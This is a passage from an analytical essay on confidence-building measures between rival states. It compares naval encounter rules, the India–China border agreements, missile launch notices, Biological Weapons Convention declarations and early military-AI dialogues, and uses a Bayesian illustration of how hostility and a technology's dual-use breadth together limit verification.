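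Even so, the talks have continued. In November 2025 officers met in Hawaii and reviewed typical encounters and how well the two sides had carried out the rules, according to a Chinese navy statement reported by the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). They met there again in May 2026. This time U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) wrote about reducing the risk of unsafe encounters, without blaming China for them. The two forces have had no fatal collision since 2001, though nobody can tell how much the agreements contributed to that.

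### The border between India and China

India and China made several agreements between 1993 and 2013 to keep the peace on their disputed border. The 1996 agreement has quite precise rules, and soldiers with binoculars could check much of what it requires. Neither army may open fire within two kilometres of the "line of actual control", which separates the areas they hold. Combat aircraft must stay ten kilometres away from the line unless the other side gives permission, and each side must announce nearby exercises of more than about 5,000 troops.

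But the two governments have never agreed where the line runs. They promised in 1996 to exchange maps, exchanged them only for the least disputed stretch, and gave up on the rest in the early 2000s. A patrol could therefore believe it was on its own side while the other army saw an intrusion. In June 2020 soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley, and 20 Indians and at least four Chinese died. Both sides kept to the rule on firearms that night, which is why CNAS thinks the agreements probably saved lives.

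The two armies then made new arrangements while relations were still very bad. They pulled back from several places and left buffer zones that neither would patrol. In October 2024 they agreed on patrols in the last two areas of the standoff, although each still had tens of thousands of troops near the border. The United States and the Soviet Union had likewise set up their hotline soon after the Cuban missile crisis. A frightening incident can make rivals want a CBM, even though hostility makes CBMs harder to keep.

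### Notices of missile launches

Long-range missiles are a narrow subject, yet the United States and China have barely managed to discuss them. Officials held nuclear arms control talks in November 2023, but China suspended further talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. China also has a military reason for secrecy. Its arsenal is much smaller than the American one, and whatever it reveals about its missiles could help the United States destroy them in a first strike.

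Missile launch notices involve the same technology whichever two states exchange them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to warn each other before launching long-range missiles. China and Russia made a similar agreement in 2009 and extended it in 2020. The United States and China have no such agreement, although China gave Washington some warning before it fired a missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Chinese officers would find a notice to Washington no harder to write than one to Moscow, so the technology cannot explain why the United States and China have no agreement.

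Present-day distrust cannot fully explain it either, because the United States and Russia kept exchanging notices after 2022 despite trusting each other very little. They made their agreement while relations were improving, and it has outlasted the improvement. A CBM may depend more on how two states get on when they create it than on how they get on later. Most of the cyber links that the two countries set up in 2013 lapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014, less than a year later. That could be because the links were new, but they also covered a much broader technology, so the case is ambiguous.

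### Declarations about biology

Biology is a better test of the effect of breadth. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Its drafters used a "general purpose criterion" rather than a list of forbidden objects. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), by the analyst Richard Guthrie, explains that this criterion bans everything relevant to the convention unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose and in suitable types and quantities. This solves the problem of definition for any future germ or toxin, but outsiders still have to find out why a state holds it.

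In 1986 the members agreed to send each other information every year, in what they call confidence-building measures. The present forms ask about:

- research centres, laboratories and biological defence programmes;
- unusual outbreaks of disease;
- scientific publications;
- laws and regulations;
- past programmes for biological attack or defence;
- vaccine factories.

For decades most members sent no return, and the share that did passed one half only in 2021, according to Shearer, Potter and colleagues' *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024). It has risen since. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives 106 returns in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members (57 per cent) had sent that year's return, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit expected another record (*Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production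 and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, 2025).

Participation grew while relations between the leading members worsened. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukraine, which Washington denied. In December 2025 the members could not adopt a programme of work for their annual meeting, according to the draft report of the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025).

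Training is a likelier cause of the rise than trust. In *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), a United Nations transcript of talks in Geneva, the head of the convention's support unit said the unit had run 55 training events since 2022 for officials from 145 member states. The number of members that had never sent a return fell from 62 in 2020 to 35. He listed mundane obstacles: officials lacked time, staff and technical knowledge, and many had no legal power to demand information from other ministries.

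Breadth adds to that work. Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 diplomats and independent experts, who said it was hard to identify the relevant programmes when they were spread across ministries, universities and companies. By contrast, a government declaring its missiles has to ask only its own armed forces.

The returns have been much less successful at building confidence. Shearer's interviewees worried about omissions and false entries, and expected states not to declare anything incriminating. From 1987, the Soviet Union submitted returns while running a huge secret weapons programme. Some errors are unintentional, because governments differ on what counts as biological defence. The forms have also changed little since 1991, when a laboratory's floor space and staff numbers were more informative than they are now. Researchers can do a lot of dangerous work on a small scale, in ordinary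 laboratories that the forms may not cover. But if the forms required more information, fewer states might fill them in.

Few people read the returns. In a survey of about 60 officials at a workshop in late 2024, only 7 per cent said they regularly looked at other countries' returns, while 59 per cent said they hardly ever or never did. In 2025 about two-thirds of the countries that submitted returns let only other members see them, so outside experts could not analyse them either. Many delegations told Shearer and colleagues that compiling the return helped them understand their own country's biological research and safeguards, but this benefit does not reassure a rival.

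### The cases side by side

The table sorts these cases, along with some from cyberspace and AI, by technology and by relations between the states. The biological returns appear twice because a large multilateral measure includes both friendly and hostile pairs of states.

| | Narrow, observable subject | Broad, dual-use subject |
|---|---|---|
| **Workable relations** | Chinese–Russian launch notices: agreed in 2009, extended in 2020. Vienna Document in the 1990s: notices, data and inspections | Biological returns among most members: more than half take part, few read them. UN cyber directory among most members: tested, effect unproven. American declaration on military AI: 58 states, little that others can check |
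| **Hostile relations** | US–Russian launch notices: continued after 2022. US–Chinese encounters: talks stopped and resumed, risky intercepts continued. Indian–Chinese border: broke down in 2020, partly rebuilt. US–Chinese nuclear talks: suspended in 2024 | Biological returns between the United States and Russia: both take part, and Washington still accuses Moscow of having a weapons programme. US–Russian cyber links: mostly lapsed in 2014. US–Chinese AI channel: announced in September 2026, too new to judge |

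The table is enough to reject the simplest version of each explanation. The breadth of a subject does not by itself determine whether CBMs succeed. Hostile states have had serious trouble with subjects as narrow as aircraft and border patrols, while states have run CBMs on biology, a broad subject, for almost forty years.

When relations are workable, the columns still differ. European states with tanks to declare moved from notices to inspections, while states with laboratories or computer networks to declare have stayed with forms, contacts and exercises. Breadth seems to limit how far a CBM can develop, even where it does not stop states from starting one. In the hostile row, the columns are harder to tell apart because the narrow measures did badly too.

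The table cannot show which cause matters more. It has only twelve entries, most of them involve the United States, China or Russia, and "hostile" is a matter of judgement. The United States and China were on better terms in 2014 than in 2022, yet the table puts them in the same row for both years.

Success rates can also hide the effect of breadth, because states choose which measures to attempt. Suppose they could try ten measures on a narrow technology and ten on a broad one. They try eight of the narrow ones, and five last. They expect most of the broad ones to fail, so they try only the three easiest, and two last. The success rates are almost equal, at 63 and 67 per cent, but the narrow technology ends up with five lasting measures and the broad one with two. The table has the same bias, because it cannot include inspections of AI laboratories that nobody tried to negotiate. It could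 also be biased against narrow subjects, since rivals put most effort into the weapons and places they are most likely to fight over.

### Could breadth help?

Breadth might even make confidence-building measures easier. Two governments that cannot talk about AI that selects targets can start with medical software or preventing collisions between cargo ships, and build working contacts for later. They would have no such alternative in a negotiation on missiles. The United States and China began with civilian AI at the United Nations, and their present dialogue grew out of trade talks.

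AI also creates some dangers that rivals share. CNAS bases its proposals on all countries' interest in preventing an inadvertent war, and points out that armed forces want technology that works. Software that fails in unfamiliar conditions can kill an army's own troops.

The biological returns give this argument some support. The convention provides for scientific cooperation as well as banning weapons, and Shearer's interviewees from poorer countries valued the returns as a way to find partners and assistance. A government that does not especially fear a biological attack therefore still has a reason to take part, while a country without missiles has much less to gain from a missile treaty.

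The reply is that broad agendas produce vague texts. Puscas observed that in the talks on autonomous weapons, states with very different aims all spoke in favour of CBMs. Some insisted that CBMs must not replace a treaty, while others saw them as a goal in themselves that need not lead to one. Hardly anyone had discussed what the measures would contain. Such support may disappear once somebody writes down a specific duty.

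A broad agenda also lets states hold up one subject because of another. Since 2023 a working group has tried to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention by consensus, with CBMs, verification, scientific advice, aid and sanctions all in one package. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text by the end of August 2026. They settled the part on CBMs on the last day of the August session, after Iran and the United States both asked for more time. But no part is final until the members accept the whole, so a dispute over sanctions could still block the text on CBMs at the final session in December.

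When one forum stalls, states can look for another. Individual delegates have wondered whether a different forum would work better for biological weapons, and Guthrie, writing for CBW Events, calls the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. It has no clause on scientific cooperation, so negotiators would no longer have to balance aid against investigations. That would simplify the talks but remove the benefit that brings in poorer countries. For military AI, states can already choose between the United Nations, the talks on autonomous weapons, a series of summits and direct dialogue. A government that dislikes a proposal in one can say it belongs in another.

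On this evidence, breadth probably helps states to open a conversation and hinders them when they try to agree on anything specific.

### How hostility and breadth combine

Hostility raises the amount of evidence that a state demands, and breadth lowers the amount available. Bayes' rule shows how the two interact. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a government will relax only when it thinks there is at most a 10 per cent chance that its neighbour's programme is aimed at it, which is odds of 1 to 9. The evidence it needs is:

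required likelihood ratio = prior odds of a hostile purpose ÷ acceptable odds

A fairly friendly government might start with a 20 per cent belief that the other state's purpose is hostile, or odds of 1 to 4. To lower that to 10 per cent, it needs evidence 2.25 times as likely under a peaceful purpose as under a hostile one. A government that starts at 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1, needs evidence 36 times as likely to reach the same level.

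An inspection of a missile programme might supply a ratio of 50, which would satisfy both governments. A visit to an AI data centre might supply a ratio of only 3, which is enough for the friendly government but would still leave the hostile one putting the chance of a hostile purpose at 57 per cent. The measure fails only when hostility and breadth are combined, so it makes little sense to ask which is the main obstacle. The two states could succeed if better relations lowered the initial suspicion to 25 per cent, or if engineers improved the monitoring enough to raise the ratio from 3 to 36.

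In practice, breadth and rivalry also reinforce each other. A hostile host admits fewer visitors, which further reduces the evidence. Breadth can also create hostility. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China because China's armed forces could use them. Chinese companies need the same chips for commercial products, so Beijing sees the restrictions as an attempt to hold back its economy. Missile parts have few civilian uses, so a ban on selling them would not have affected Chinese banks and hospitals.

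However, the calculation applies only where a state is unsure what its rival is doing. In the Pacific and on the Indian border, the main difficulty was that governments disagreed about who had a right to be there. American pilots knew how close the Chinese fighters had come, and the soldiers at Galwan could see each other. Better evidence about the other side's equipment would not have settled the disagreement.
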